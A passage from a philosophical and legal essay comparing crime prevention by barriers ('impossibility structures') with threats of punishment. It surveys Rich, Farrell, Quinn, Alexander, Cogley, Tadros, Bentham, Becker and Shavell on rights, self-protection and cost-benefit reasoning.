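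Mayton's objection to later punishment is also weaker here. He welcomes deterrence as a way to control armed robbery, and he accepts criminal penalties for breaking the limits on campaign contributions. A payment is a physical act that anyone can measure, so the law need not deter much lawful conduct. Speech offences are far vaguer because they often depend on what the words might lead a listener to think or do.

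Some of Emerson's reasons do apply to medicines. Patients may suffer while they wait for a useful drug, and officials can expect more blame for approving a dangerous drug than for delaying a good one. But these are reasons to approve drugs faster and more openly, and few people would take them as reasons to let manufacturers sell untested drugs and prosecute the manufacturers later. So the free-speech ranking depends on the high value of speech and on how badly officials tend to judge it in advance, and it does not apply to prevention in general.

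### Barriers without a finding about anyone

A drug regulator examines a drug before keeping it off the market, but Rich's impossibility structures restrict people without anyone examining them first. He defines these structures by three features: the government requires them, they make the crime practically impossible instead of merely unwise, and they apply without any court having found that a particular person is likely to offend.

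The government's involvement brings constitutional limits into play. It also makes the barrier effective, because a legal requirement reaches people who would never have chosen to install the barrier themselves. The requirement can be indirect. On Rich's definition, a government that withheld benefits from carmakers until they fitted speed limiters would still be creating an impossibility structure.

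A barrier imposed without a finding like the one behind a restraining order must be justified by the danger of the conduct and by how little the barrier takes away from everyone else. This is true even of a barrier that affects only one group, such as one meant to keep convicted felons from possessing guns, because it still involves no judgment about which members of the group would have broken the law.

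Rich also counts it as a benefit that outright prevention doesn't depend on individual judgments. Police, prosecutors and judges choose whom to investigate, charge and punish, and racial prejudice or personal dislike can influence their choices. Police also stop and question innocent people. A barrier that treats everyone alike avoids both problems. It also saves the cost of prison, which averaged just under $24,000 a year per prisoner in the figures Rich used. People may also come to see the conduct as something one doesn't do, and pressure anyone who still tries.

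### What barriers cost people who obey the law

The main drawback of barriers, apart from the lost freedom to offend, is that they block lawful acts. A sensor may misread a sober driver as drunk. Many crimes also depend on intentions or circumstances that no device can measure, so the designer has to block too much, too little, or some of each. The rule itself may also be too broad. A speed limit already slows some people who could safely drive faster, and a device that enforced it perfectly would slow all of them.

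If a barrier takes away something the Constitution protects, the government may owe the person a hearing. American courts weigh the importance of what she stands to lose, the risk of error, the value of extra safeguards, and the burden on the government. Rich doubts that an automated barrier can easily give people proper notice or a chance to answer. He suggests keeping records of its decisions and letting people challenge the technology. That would help someone the device repeatedly blocks by mistake, but it wouldn't make up for a trip or sale she had already missed.

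Barriers can also make people do things. A door that requires a spoken passcode makes everyone who uses it prove that they are not trespassing. Other barriers collect information, often about lawful conduct that falls just short of a crime. A filter against child pornography might record who looks at legal pornography at home, and a speed limiter could include a tracker that records where the car goes. A lock or a barred window collects nothing, so the loss of privacy depends on the device. Some barriers restrict potential victims. To prevent identity theft, the government might make email providers block every message that contains a Social Security number. Rich thinks that restricting victims needs more justification than restricting would-be offenders, since victims are less to blame.

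Outright prevention can also harm society as a whole. A thwarted offender may use another method or commit another crime. Those who get past the barrier are likely to be the most determined, and they may go unpunished if the police have moved on to other work. Fewer trials mean fewer occasions to teach people why the conduct is wrong. A speed limiter might also stop someone from rushing an injured person to hospital, and drivers would be tempted to misuse an emergency override.

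Rich adds that barriers can hide the law from the people it governs. A trial is public, and an unjust prosecution may provoke a campaign for repeal. Someone whose device lacks a function may never learn that the government had it removed, so she doesn't know there is anything to complain about. Emerson made a similar objection to censors who work out of public view. A legislature could reduce the problem by requiring the device to notify users which law it is enforcing.

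A barrier can even make it harder to judge later whether someone had a guilty intention. Without a barrier, trying to do something forbidden is some evidence of that intention. But Rich points out that once people know a device will stop them if they go too far, an innocent person may rely on it instead of being careful. If a man has had two drinks and tries to start a car that has an alcohol detector, he may be planning to drive drunk, or he may be using the detector to check whether he is fit to drive.

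Because of these drawbacks, barriers need a stronger justification than threats of punishment in many cases, but the lack of a prior court finding doesn't establish this on its own. A criminal law also applies to everyone before any court has found anything about them. People who obey it can lose lawful opportunities too, as Mayton's booksellers did when they dropped books they had every right to sell. But a bookseller who is confident of his rights can keep the book on the shelf and defend it in court, whereas a person facing a barrier has to persuade someone to change the device.

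How much that difference matters depends on how accurately the device can distinguish lawful acts from crimes. Automatic deadbolts on every door would keep burglars out and burden everyone else with little more than the price of the lock. A filter that has to distinguish threats from jokes will silence some innocent people before they can explain themselves.

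## The view that one right of self-protection justifies both

A householder can protect her house by bolting the door, which is outright prevention, or by announcing that she will prosecute trespassers, which is a threat of punishment. Some philosophers argue that she exercises the same right either way, the right to protect herself against wrongdoing, and that the state's right to punish derives from it. Farrell (1995), in *Deterrence and the Just Distribution of Harm*, finds it extraordinary that this idea has received so little attention. Writers on punishment usually justify it by its good results, by desert, or by some mixture of the two.

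If one right of self-protection justifies both threatening punishment and preventing conduct outright, neither method starts out easier to justify, and the remaining question is how far each may go. Daniel Farrell, Warren Quinn and Larry Alexander all trace the two methods to a common source, but they set very different limits.

### Farrell's principle for distributing harm

Suppose a man attacks a woman with a knife, and she can save herself only by breaking his arm. Farrell, in *The Justification of Deterrent Violence* (1990), bases the woman's right to do so on a principle of distributive justice. When someone knowingly and wrongfully forces another person to choose between harming him and being harmed herself, justice allows her to let the harm fall on him. The principle doesn't depend on whether he deserves to suffer, but the harm must be roughly proportional to what she would otherwise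 suffer.

Now suppose the attack is over, there are no police, and the neighbours were watching. If she does nothing, some of them might decide that she is an easy target. Farrell counts an increased risk of harm as a harm in itself. The attacker has created this risk, so she again has to choose between harming him and being worse off herself. She may therefore punish him to discourage the neighbours, even if she never threatened him beforehand.

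But the principle only lets her undo the damage. Suppose the attack raised her yearly risk of assault from 10 to 15 per cent. She may do what it takes to bring the risk back to 10 per cent, but she may not use him to reduce it to 5 per cent, because he isn't responsible for the danger she was already in.

Farrell thinks an advance threat can justify more punishment than the principle alone. In his example, the principle would let a victim imprison her attacker for six months, but it would take about two years to deter him from attacking again. Farrell thinks she may imprison him for two years if she threatened to do so before he attacked. The attacker could object that her credibility is at stake only because she chose to make the threat. Farrell replies that she had to choose between policies. Attackers run a greater risk of harm if she makes threats and carries them out when her safety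 requires it, while she runs a greater risk if she doesn't. She may choose the policy that puts the risk on attackers, who can avoid it by leaving her alone.

Farrell also holds that the threatener owes the person she threatens a justification for the threat itself, since she is trying to limit his choices. She may threaten only potential wrongdoers and not, say, their relatives. She may not use threats to stop people from doing what they have a right to do. The most she may threaten for an offence is what she would be permitted to do to someone to stop him from committing it.

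### Quinn's automatic device

Parents may punish their children as part of raising them, but it is not a liberal state's role to raise adults. Locking people up or taking their property would also normally violate their rights. Quinn (1985) therefore asks, in *The Right to Threaten and the Right to Punish*, how a community acquires a right to punish adults.

His answer starts with the threat. People may threaten would-be attackers in order to protect themselves. If it didn't violate an offender's rights to make him subject to the threat, Quinn argues, it doesn't violate them to punish him as threatened. The connecting argument uses an imaginary automatic device, and it is easiest to follow from an ordinary fence:

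1. A householder may put up a spiked fence that will injure anyone who climbs it, if intruders can see the spikes and stay out.
2. Some determined intruders will get over the fence anyway. The spikes still protect her, because the prospect of injury discourages other people from trying.
3. If discouraging people is a good enough reason for the spikes, the injury could come after the intruder has crossed. She may replace the fence with a machine that detects intruders and penalizes them later, provided that everyone knows about it.
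4. A community may install similar machines to penalize other serious crimes.
5. If the community may have a machine impose these penalties, it may also have people impose them.

The argument's third step moves from outright prevention to a threat of punishment. It replaces spikes that keep a man out with a machine that hurts him the day after he intrudes, too late to prevent the intrusion. But spikes can also injure a man without stopping him, if he cuts his leg on them and climbs in anyway. Few people would say that the householder wronged him, so it is hard to see why the injury would become wrong merely because it came a day later.

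Critics mostly attack the fifth step, arguing that the machine hides a separate human decision to punish. Farrell, one of these critics, accepts the use of the machine but thinks that people who carry out a threat themselves need a further reason to do so at the time.

Farrell also points out that any real device would also harm some innocent people, and that everyone would know this. Its owners would have to justify both its mistakes and people's fear of them. Those mistakes would usually harm their victims more than the mistakes of a barrier such as the drunk-driving detector.

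### Alexander's satellite

Alexander (1980), in *The Doomsday Machine*, had already used an automatic device to reach a much more drastic conclusion. He distinguishes giving people what they deserve from preventing violations of rights. He argues that when the state punishes to prevent violations, its action is more like locking a door than giving wrongdoers what they deserve.

He imagines a satellite that can detect every crime and determine the offender's state of mind. If someone knowingly commits a crime without an excuse or justification, the satellite disintegrates him, even for overstaying in a parking space. Everyone knows about the satellite, and nobody can stop it. Most people would find this as excessive as hanging pickpockets.

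Alexander tries to change their minds with more modest cases. A burglar with a bad heart phones a householder to say he is coming that night, and asks him to leave his valuables in plain sight because the strain of searching might kill him. The householder hides them on the top shelf of a closet and comes home to find the burglar dead. Another would-be thief writes to a castle owner that he plans to break in and cannot swim, so his death will be the owner's fault unless the owner drains the moat. A third vows to go after some jewels even if their owner puts them at the top of an unclimbable cliff.

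Hardly anyone thinks these owners must make theft safer. Alexander says the satellite case is no different, because in every case someone knowingly risks death to violate another person's rights.

Alexander considers several possible differences between the satellite and the moat. The satellite never misses, but the people he informally polled didn't think it would matter if it detected only one crime in three, or if a thief could swim the moat one time in three. Nor did they mind a delay between crime and death, especially after he replaced the moat with snakes whose venom takes a year to kill. Another difference is that a moat can stop a theft, while the satellite acts when the crime is complete. Alexander answers with a diamond that has a bomb inside and a notice warning thieves about it. The explosion would destroy the diamond too, so the bomb can protect it only by deterring thieves.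 He thinks a thief would have no valid objection.

Alexander concludes that prevention has to satisfy two principles. The wrongful act principle requires that the person under threat have no right to do the act, and the notice principle requires that he have adequate warning. Proportionality is a principle of retribution, so it doesn't apply. His deeper justification is that competent adults may gamble away what they would otherwise deserve to keep. In his view, a state that attaches a terrible penalty to a crime offers a poor but fair gamble, and a criminal who takes it can't complain when he loses.

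Alexander admits that notice is harder to define than it looks, because an offender may know the penalty but badly underestimate his chance of suffering it. Alexander is also uneasy about conscientious objectors, who break the law because they sincerely but mistakenly believe that they must. He suggests that other people might have to share the burden of such a mistake.

### The machine gun on the courthouse roof

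Alexander applies his principles to a case in which five hundred sunbathers are trespassing on a small town's courthouse lawn. The sheriff could carry them off one by one, or spend much of the town's budget on deputies. Alexander says the sheriff may instead put an automatic machine gun on the roof, tell the sunbathers that it will start firing across the lawn in five minutes, and leave. If so, Alexander adds, it seems to follow that the town council could make death by machine gun the penalty for trespass, although he leaves open whether human control over the penalty makes a difference.

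Finkelstein calls this kind of theory the Extreme Account, and Farrell describes Alexander's single penalty for every offence as "very odd". But Alexander can point out that people accept some disproportionate harms. For example, a car park may have spikes at the exit that ruin the tyres of a driver who tries to leave the wrong way, and new tyres can cost far more than a parking fee.

Even so, someone can accept ruined tyres without accepting five hundred deaths. The machine gun example is a good reason to reject the claim that a wrongful act and fair notice are enough, but it doesn't show that either condition is unnecessary or that the right of self-protection doesn't exist. Farrell justifies threats by appeal to much the same right and still requires proportionality.

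Anyone who accepts the moat and rejects the machine gun still has to explain the difference. In *Fortifying the Self-Defense Justification of Punishment*, the philosopher Zac Cogley (2017) discusses a version in which Alexander protects his rose bushes by moving them to an island surrounded by sharks, and then by digging a shark-filled moat. Cogley notes that the island uses a natural danger, that the moat is on private land, and that thieves can easily stay away from it. These points do little to explain the difference, because a moat is as artificial as a machine gun, and the sunbathers can also avoid the danger by leaving the lawn.

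A better explanation is that a moat keeps people out even if nobody ever drowns in it, whereas the gun clears the lawn only through the prospect of killing whoever stays. The castle's owner also can't drain the moat without giving up his protection, but the sheriff could clear the lawn without the gun, with hard work and more money. Alexander says that the sheriff need not use the least force that would work, so he drops the necessity requirement as well as proportionality. Restoring the necessity requirement would protect the sunbathers without making the castle's owner drain his moat. If a cheap net would stop the thief from drowning and still keep him out, the owner should install one.

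The philosopher Alan Goldman had objected that a warning can't make an unjust penalty just, so a society that warns thieves it will cut off their hands would still be wrong to do it. Alexander replies that Goldman merely asserts that proportionality applies. That is fair, but the argument from gambling also has a gap. A library might announce that it will burn down the house of anyone who knowingly keeps a book too long. A borrower who does so has no right to keep the book and knows the penalty, but it doesn't follow that the library had any right to put his house at risk.

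### Otsuka on using people as means

Quinn takes seriously the Kantian objection that punishing for deterrence means using one person to frighten others. Otsuka (1996) explains in *Quinn on punishment and using persons as means* that Quinn denies that self-protection can justify punishing an aggressor solely because the punishment deters other people. In Quinn's theory, the justification comes from the earlier threat against the aggressor himself. The automatic device makes this look plausible because its owners hope nobody will set it off, so they foresee the harm it does without intending it.

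Otsuka argues that Quinn's premise implies more than Quinn accepts. If people have a right to protect themselves, they may punish an aggressor to deter others, and state officials may do the same on behalf of everyone who has that right. Farrell's example of the watching neighbours makes this more plausible. The attacker has increased the danger from the neighbours, so a victim who punishes him to deter them is making him bear the consequences of something he did.

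This defence covers only the extra danger that the attacker caused. For the rest of the danger, Quinn can point to the threat, but the punishment is still meant to be unpleasant. The machine example does not change the fact that officials who lock up a burglar to make future threats credible are imposing a hardship because it is a hardship.

But it may be a mistake to rely so heavily on whether someone is used as a means. Sverdlik, in *The Permissibility of Deterrence*, points out that people use bus drivers as means every day without wronging them. And a man who sets off a bomb in his garden for fun, knowing it will kill his neighbour, does a terrible wrong without using the neighbour as a means. On Sverdlik's reading of Kant, the important requirement is to treat people as ends.

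One way to apply this is to ask whether the state gave the offender's interests any weight when it chose the penalty. A state that used Alexander's satellite against parking offenders would give their lives no weight, while a short prison sentence might pass if nothing milder would protect people. *Deterrent Punishment and Respect for Persons* similarly argues that a state can punish for deterrence and still respect offenders as long as it doesn't punish the innocent or punish the guilty excessively.

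### Boonin's charges and Cogley's defence

The philosopher David Boonin would abolish punishment and make offenders compensate their victims instead. He thinks the self-defence theory is one of the more promising attempts to justify punishment, but he raises four objections to it. Cogley answers them with a principle like Farrell's, which he extends to let a third party protect the victim. The state acts as that third party when it punishes.

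Boonin's first objection concerns a state that threatens to punish offenders' children as well as the offenders, and saves five other innocent people from crime for every child it harms. A theory that tries to shift harm away from the innocent seems to recommend this. Cogley replies that the principle lets the state shift harm only onto the person whose wrongdoing made the harm unavoidable, and the children did no such wrong. He borrows an example from Deirdre Golash, in which Charles Manson's cellmate threatens a woman's life. She may not kill Manson to distract the cellmate, whatever Manson has done in the past.

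Golash's example protects the children, but it also raises a difficulty about ordinary offenders. If Manson can't be made to suffer for his cellmate's attack, it is unclear why a burglar should go to prison to prevent burglaries by strangers. Bronsther (2018), in *Two Theories of Deterrent Punishment*, suggests that offenders contribute to a general threat of crime as factories contribute to smog. Everyone has to buy locks and worry, and each burglar is partly responsible. On this view, the state may make him repair his share of the damage by using him to reduce future crime. This connects the burglar to the strangers, whereas Manson has no such connection to his cellmate. But one burglar's share is probably small and nobody could measure it, so the theory can hardly support a long sentence. Bronsther thinks it would justify only much milder punishment than American courts now impose, mainly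 because severe sentences do little to deter crime.

Boonin also objects that the theory allows too much punishment in some cases, as with the shark-filled moat, and too little in others. Cogley answers the first objection by insisting on proportionality. To illustrate the second, suppose a $500 fine deters almost everyone from arson, and only death or torture would deter the rest. A $1,000 fine would then provide no extra protection, so the theory doesn't allow it, though many people would think even $1,000 absurdly lenient. Cogley accepts this result because the only reason for the extra $500 would be that arsonists deserve it, and the theory doesn't treat that as a reason to punish.

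The objection about provocation is harder to answer. Angry people are less likely to weigh the consequences, so deterring them may take a bigger threat. If a $1,000 fine best deters unprovoked assault and a $2,000 fine best deters provoked assault, the theory seems to justify punishing the provoked attacker more, though most people think he should be punished less. Cogley replies that the provoked attacker is less responsible for the harm. Someone with a shield may deflect two rocks back at a malicious thrower, but only one at a careless thrower who is half responsible. Cogley adds that people who attack without provocation are a greater danger to everyone else. The reply works, but it brings blame back into a theory that was supposed to justify punishment without appealing to desert. Cogley can say that blame only determines who should bear a harm that somebody has to bear, and never makes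 suffering good in itself.

Finally, Boonin argues that the harm the theory justifies isn't really punishment. A woman who deflects a rock with her shield foresees that it will hit the thrower, but she doesn't aim to hurt him and expresses no condemnation. Cogley replies that a victim who makes an example of her attacker does intend his pain, to deter others. And if the state publishes a list of wrongs and punishes people only after convicting them at a trial, its punishment condemns them whatever its purpose. With this reply, Cogley saves the theory as a theory of punishment but concedes that carrying out a threat involves intended harm and public condemnation, which many barriers do not.

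### Tadros's duty to protect others

Tadros starts from what the offender owes rather than what the victim may do. He accepts what he calls the Means Principle, which forbids harming one person simply as a means of benefiting others, but he allows exceptions. One is for offenders, because they have a duty to repair their wrongs by protecting people from future crimes.

A burglar wrongs one household, but his punishment mostly protects others. According to Cogley, Tadros addresses this difficulty by appealing to further duties. Suppose two burglars each owe protection to their own victim, but each is better placed to protect the other's victim. They ought to agree to protect each other's victims instead. Tadros holds that wrongdoers have a duty to make such agreements and act on them, and that other people may force them to make the same sacrifice even if they never agreed.

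This explains why the state may use offenders and not their children, since only the offenders have incurred the duty. But it relies heavily on an agreement that nobody made.

Tadros's theory also makes punishment harder to justify than stopping the same crime. A guard who holds a burglar back only enforces a duty the burglar already had, the duty not to burgle. A court that imprisons a burglar enforces a new duty that arises from the crime, so it has to show that he committed the burglary, that the new duty extends to protecting strangers, and that the sentence doesn't exceed what the duty requires.

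### One right under different limits

Farrell comes closest to treating the two methods equally, because he gives deterrent punishment the same upper limit as direct self-defence. Even so, he allows self-defence against some people who may not be punished. He thinks a person may sometimes use force against an innocent attacker whom someone else has brainwashed. His principle would not justify punishing that attacker afterwards, because it makes people bear harm only for an informed, wrongful choice.

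Self-defence and threats of punishment also differ in whether they require notice. Finkelstein observes that someone facing an imminent attack need not warn the attacker before defending herself. A threat of punishment, however, can deter only people who know of it in advance. Alexander's notice principle therefore makes sense for threats but is too strict for ordinary self-defence, which counts against his claim that the same two principles govern both.

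These differences make outright prevention easier to justify when it affects only an attacker, but not necessarily when it affects everyone. *A New Societal Self-Defense Theory of Punishment* treats surveillance and punishment as alternative ways of protecting the same rights. A government could prevent more crimes by putting cameras and police officers everywhere, even in bedrooms, but people who would never commit a crime would lose their privacy. Most people who care about rights would probably leave some crimes possible where crime is rare, though they might accept more surveillance where it is common. But threatening intruders with a year in prison takes away no freedom that law-abiding people had a right to, because nobody was entitled to intrude.

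The legal scholar Mendlow argues that the state's authority to punish a type of wrong extends no further than its authority to stop that wrong by direct force, a limit he calls the Enforceability Constraint. If he is right, the state can't justify threatening punishment for a type of wrong that it would never be entitled to stop directly. American free-speech law seems to be a counterexample. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice White was prepared to uphold criminal convictions on facts that would not have justified stopping publication.

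The two positions are compatible if White's objection was to acting before the harm was clear. The government may be entitled to stop a disclosure that will get soldiers killed, yet be unable to prove in advance that a particular article will do so. A single right of self-protection could then justify both prevention and punishment while requiring different evidence for each. The government would have to prove the danger before publication to stop the article, while punishing the editor would require proof of what he did and that he was to blame.

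## The view that neither comes first and costs decide

Jeremy Bentham thought that every law should aim to increase the total happiness of the community. That standard applies equally to a prison sentence and a locked gate, so neither starts with an advantage. Most economists who write about law enforcement reason similarly, though they usually measure gains and losses in money rather than in pleasure and pain.

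### When Bentham would not punish

In *Cases Unmeet for Punishment*, a chapter of his 1789 book, Bentham describes four situations in which a state should not punish. Punishment is groundless if the act does no harm overall, perhaps because the person affected freely consented. It is ineffective if it cannot prevent the act, for example because nobody knows about the law or the offender is insane, very young or drunk. It is unprofitable if it does more harm than it prevents, and needless if the state could prevent the harm just as well by less harmful means.

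Bentham's own example of a less burdensome method is persuasion. If a writer spreads harmful ideas about people's duties, Bentham would have others answer him in print instead of prosecuting him. The same test could also favour a barrier, such as the drunk-driving detector, if it imposed a smaller burden than trials and prisons.

Bentham also divides the costs of punishment by who bears them. People who obey the law lose whatever they would have gained from the forbidden act. People who break it live in fear of being caught. If they are caught, they suffer the penalty, and their families and friends suffer too. A barrier that always worked would remove all of these costs except the first, since a thief who can't get in goes without the goods, as does one who is afraid to try. But a barrier that also blocks lawful acts adds a cost that a clear and accurate threat would avoid.

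Neither threatening punishment nor preventing conduct outright does more good than harm if the law forbids something harmless. Sverdlik (2022), in *Deterrent Punishment in Utilitarianism*, uses the example of witchcraft. Punishing supposed witches causes them pain and prevents no harm, however well it deters others from trying spells.

### Becker's condition

The economist Gary Becker turned this kind of weighing into algebra. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offence if he expects to do better by it than by using his time and money in some other way. Suppose the offence would gain him an amount *g*, the chance of conviction is *p*, and the penalty is as bad for him as losing an amount *f*. If he is risk-neutral, meaning that he cares only about the average outcome, the offence is worth *g* − *pf* to him. The threat therefore deters him only if

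*p* × *f* > *g*.

For example, if a passenger saves $4 by not buying a train ticket and inspectors catch one fare dodger in 20, the fine has to exceed $80.

Real people may like or dislike risk. In Becker's model, someone who likes risk responds more to a higher chance of conviction than to an equal percentage increase in the penalty, while someone who dislikes risk responds more to the increase in the penalty. Sverdlik adds that decisions depend on how likely a person thinks punishment is, which may be far from the true chance, and that a distant penalty may worry him less than an immediate one.

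Becker doesn't assume that the state should stop every offence. He asks how many offences it should tolerate, given what it costs to prevent them, and he measures society's total loss as

*L* = *D* + *C* + *bpfO*.

*D* is the harm from offences minus the offenders' gains, *C* is the cost of catching and convicting people, and *O* is the number of offences. The last term is the cost of the punishments. For a fine, *b* is about zero, because the state receives what the offender loses. For prison, *b* is more than one, because taxpayers pay for guards and cells while the prisoner loses his earnings and freedom. Spending on barriers should be counted in the same total. Becker notes that Americans spent about $2 billion on burglar alarms, guards and other private protection in 1965, while public spending on police, criminal courts and corrections was more than $4 billion.

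Becker concludes from the formula that if all offenders were risk-neutral, the state would lose least by catching hardly anyone and imposing enormous penalties. To a risk-neutral person, a 10 per cent chance of a $1,000 penalty is as bad as a 0.1 per cent chance of a $100,000 penalty, and the second needs far fewer police. This policy is uncomfortably close to Alexander's satellite. Becker notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict, which could limit such penalties. Another limit is that few people have $100,000 to pay.

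### Shavell's four factors

The economist Steven Shavell, of Harvard Law School, asked when the state should rely on liability and when on regulation. Liability makes people pay for harm after they have caused it. It works like a threat of punishment because it leaves the act possible but makes it costly, though it isn't punishment in the full sense because it needn't condemn anyone. Regulation imposes requirements, such as an inspection a restaurant must pass before opening, whether or not any harm has occurred.

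Shavell (1983) argues in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* that the choice between liability and regulation depends on four factors, one of which is who knows more about the risk. A regulator can tell that a hotel should have sprinklers, but the owner is better placed to judge how much wood to keep in the basement. Under liability, the owner makes that decision and pays damages if he gets it wrong.

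Another factor is whether the person responsible could pay for the harm in full. Lawyers call someone who couldn't "judgment proof", and Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that this can be true of large firms as well as individuals. A cinema fire, for instance, could kill so many people that the damages would far exceed the owner's assets.

People who cause harm may also escape being sued. If a nuclear leak causes cancers many years later, the victims may be unable to show what caused their illness. Like inability to pay, this weakens the threat of a lawsuit and makes regulation more attractive.

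Administrative cost usually favours liability, because courts act only when someone has been hurt. Most dangerous behaviour, such as leaving ice on a pavement, hurts nobody. Shavell guesses that if courts had to judge all of it, they would have at least a thousand times as many cases.

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) works out how the factors combine. Suppose a factory could cause $10 million of damage but owns only $4 million, and its victims would sue successfully half the time. Its expected payment after an accident is $2 million, so it takes only as much care as it would if the damage were $2 million and it always had to pay. A regulator can require more care, but in the model he cannot see how dangerous each factory is, so he sets one standard to suit the average factory. That standard is too strict for the safest factories and too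 lax for the most dangerous.

In this model, regulation does better than liability if firms are poor, hard to sue or similar to one another, and worse if they can pay, are likely to be sued and differ widely. In intermediate cases, the state should use both. It can then set a lower standard than it would need with regulation alone, because liability will lead the more dangerous factories to do more than the minimum.

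### Before the act, after it, or after the harm

Regulation mixes prevention and threats. A fine for running a hotel without sprinklers is a threat, even though it applies before any fire. Shavell therefore treats the timing of the state's action as a separate question in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (1993), and he develops the answer in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003). The state can step in before an act, usually by preventing it. It can penalize an act afterward whether or not anyone was hurt, as when it punishes someone who shoots at a person and misses. Or it can act only once harm has occurred.

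The less officials know compared with the people they govern, the later they should intervene. If they can't tell which gun owners will threaten someone, Shavell says, it may be better to punish those who brandish a gun than to stop everyone from carrying one. If officials know more, they should intervene earlier. A farmer who doesn't know that an insecticide causes cancer won't be deterred by the prospect of paying for the cancers. However, the state could tell him about the risk, unless that is too difficult or expensive.

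Preventing conduct can be cheaper or more expensive than threatening to punish it. A fence around a reservoir is cheaper than posting police to catch polluters. A police officer in every car could prevent a great deal of bad driving, but Shavell calls the expense absurd. The drunk-driving detector replaces that officer with a sensor, so the main objection becomes the sensor's mistakes rather than the officer's wages.

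Penalizing the act can also deter people who can't pay for the harm it might cause. Shavell imagines an act that is worth 50 to the person who does it and has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm of 1,000. If he pays only when the harm occurs, he must have at least 500 to lose before the threat deters him, because 10 per cent of 500 is 50. But a penalty of 100 that is sure to follow the act will deter him if he has at least 50. So the state may not need to prevent the act outright, even when people are too poor to pay for the harm. Threatening to penalize the act may be enough, provided that officials can see it and know that it is dangerous.

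Shavell uses the theory to explain why existing law takes the forms it does, though he admits that much of this explanation is conjecture. But he would replace some existing regulation with fines or taxes based on harm, since regulators often need more information than they can get.

### A penalty too large to pay

Suppose a company would gain $300 million by releasing a banned product and has a 25 per cent chance of being caught. By Becker's condition, the penalty must exceed $300 million divided by 0.25, or $1.2 billion. But the company has only $800 million in assets. Whether a legislature threatens it with a penalty of $1.2 billion or $12 billion, the expected loss is only a quarter of $800 million, or $200 million. If a court could take the $300 million gain as well, the expected loss would rise to $275 million, still too little to deter a risk-neutral company.

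Before preventing the conduct outright, the state could try to catch more offenders. A chance of detection above 37.5 per cent would be enough to deter the offence even if the court could collect only the $800 million. The state could also threaten the managers with prison. Shavell thinks the state should generally use fines first, because they cost society less, and turn to imprisonment when offenders can't pay a large enough fine to deter them. Prison might work well here, since the managers can't pass a prison sentence on to the shareholders.

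The state could instead let only companies with enough assets or insurance enter the business. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell 2005) explains that these rules can make people more careful, but also keep out some who have little money and would have done no harm. Insurance encourages care if the insurer can see how careful its customer is; otherwise, the customer may take less care because someone else will pay. A rule requiring $1.2 billion in assets would shut out the $800 million company whatever it planned to release. It would be a licence that depends on wealth, and the state would have to justify it to every smaller company it excluded.

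If none of these measures is practical, inability to pay becomes a strong reason for prevention. The problem gets worse as the possible harm grows. A company with $800 million loses no more by causing $100 billion of damage than by causing $1 billion, so the threat gives it no extra reason to avoid the larger disaster.

### Comparing a review with a threat

Even a threat that works badly can be better than prevention if prevention blocks too much. Suppose companies plan to release 100 new products. Two would each cause harm worth *H*. The other 98 are harmless and worth $300 million each. The state can review every product before release, or it can threaten to punish companies that release harmful ones.

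The review stops both harmful products, but it also wrongly stops five harmless ones, at a cost of $1.5 billion. The threat stops one harmful product and scares one company out of releasing a harmless one. It therefore costs $300 million plus *H*. Ignoring all other costs, the review is better only if *H* is more than $1.2 billion. (This is the same figure as the penalty in the last example, but only by coincidence.)

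The result is sensitive to the number of mistakes. If the reviewers wrongly stopped only two harmless products, review would be better whenever *H* exceeded $300 million. If each review cost $5 million, the 100 reviews would raise the original threshold by $500 million, to $1.7 billion, before counting the cost of investigations and trials.

Threats can also block more useful activity than they seem to. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) describes courts that make mistakes, so companies can't predict when they will have to pay, and some give up useful projects. The state may then do better to find out in advance how risky firms are and set safety standards accordingly. In the example, if fear of a mistaken verdict kept six harmless products off the market, the review would be better however small *H* was, because it stops only five. Mayton's booksellers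 are a real case of the same effect.

We can do these sums without first deciding whether prevention or punishment is morally worse, but we have to estimate the numbers, including how well real threats and barriers work. *H* may be the hardest to estimate because the worst harms are often those that have never happened.

### Who is harmed, and why

A defender of rights can object that adding up harms leaves out who is harmed and why. Someone who considered only the total injury would tell McMahan's victim to hurt the innocent bystander instead of breaking her attacker's arm.

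The sums also count the wrongdoer's gains. Shavell measures social welfare as the benefits people get from their acts, minus the harm and the cost of enforcement, and Becker likewise subtracts offenders' gains from the damage they do. If each harmful product also earned its maker $300 million, counting that profit would raise the threshold for review from $1.2 billion to $1.5 billion. It seems odd that the public must face a greater danger before the state may step in, merely because the company would profit from causing it.

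Economists can answer part of the objection by separating the choice of legal method from the distribution of income. Shavell leaves fairness between rich and poor out of his comparison because taxes and welfare payments can deal with it more directly. That answer is reasonable when a review costs small companies more than large ones, since the state could compensate them. But money can't help someone who has died or fully make up for years spent in prison by mistake.

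Economists can also include fairness in the calculation. Polinsky and Shavell list the fairness of sanctions among the ways to extend the basic theory of law enforcement. If people dislike seeing the state punish someone unfairly, an economist can count their dislike as a cost. This counts against unfair punishments, but for the wrong reason. Jailing an innocent woman is wrong mainly because of what the state does to her, and it would be just as wrong if nobody else found out or cared.

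A better reply is that innocent people lose out under either policy. The review hurts companies whose products were harmless, while the threat fails to stop a product that hurts people. An official who refuses to compare these losses still has to choose a policy, and does so without knowing which loss is greater. Giving extra weight to losses that fall on innocent people wouldn't change the answer in this example, because it would increase both losses by the same factor.

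This reply doesn't justify punishing an offender's children, even if doing so saved lives. Rights can rule out such policies before anyone compares costs. The comparison is useful for the policies that remain, but equal dollar totals can represent very different harms. Harm of $1.2 billion might mean many deaths, or a loss of $4 each for 300 million people. A legislature could reasonably insist on a review to prevent the deaths and rely on a threat to prevent the small losses.

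## Whether a threat that has failed may be carried out

An economist can treat a threat of punishment as one policy and add up its expected costs and benefits before anyone offends. A judge sentencing a burglar has to decide whether to hurt him after the threat has already failed to protect his victim. The four views disagree about whether a good reason for making a threat is also a good reason for carrying it out.

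### Intending what it would be wrong to do

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagines a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. The threat will very probably work if the country means it, but spies would probably discover a bluff. If the enemy attacked anyway, retaliation would punish the leaders responsible, but it would also kill millions of innocent civilians. The country knows retaliating would be wrong. Yet it seems right to form the intention to retaliate, because that will probably prevent the attack without hurting anyone.

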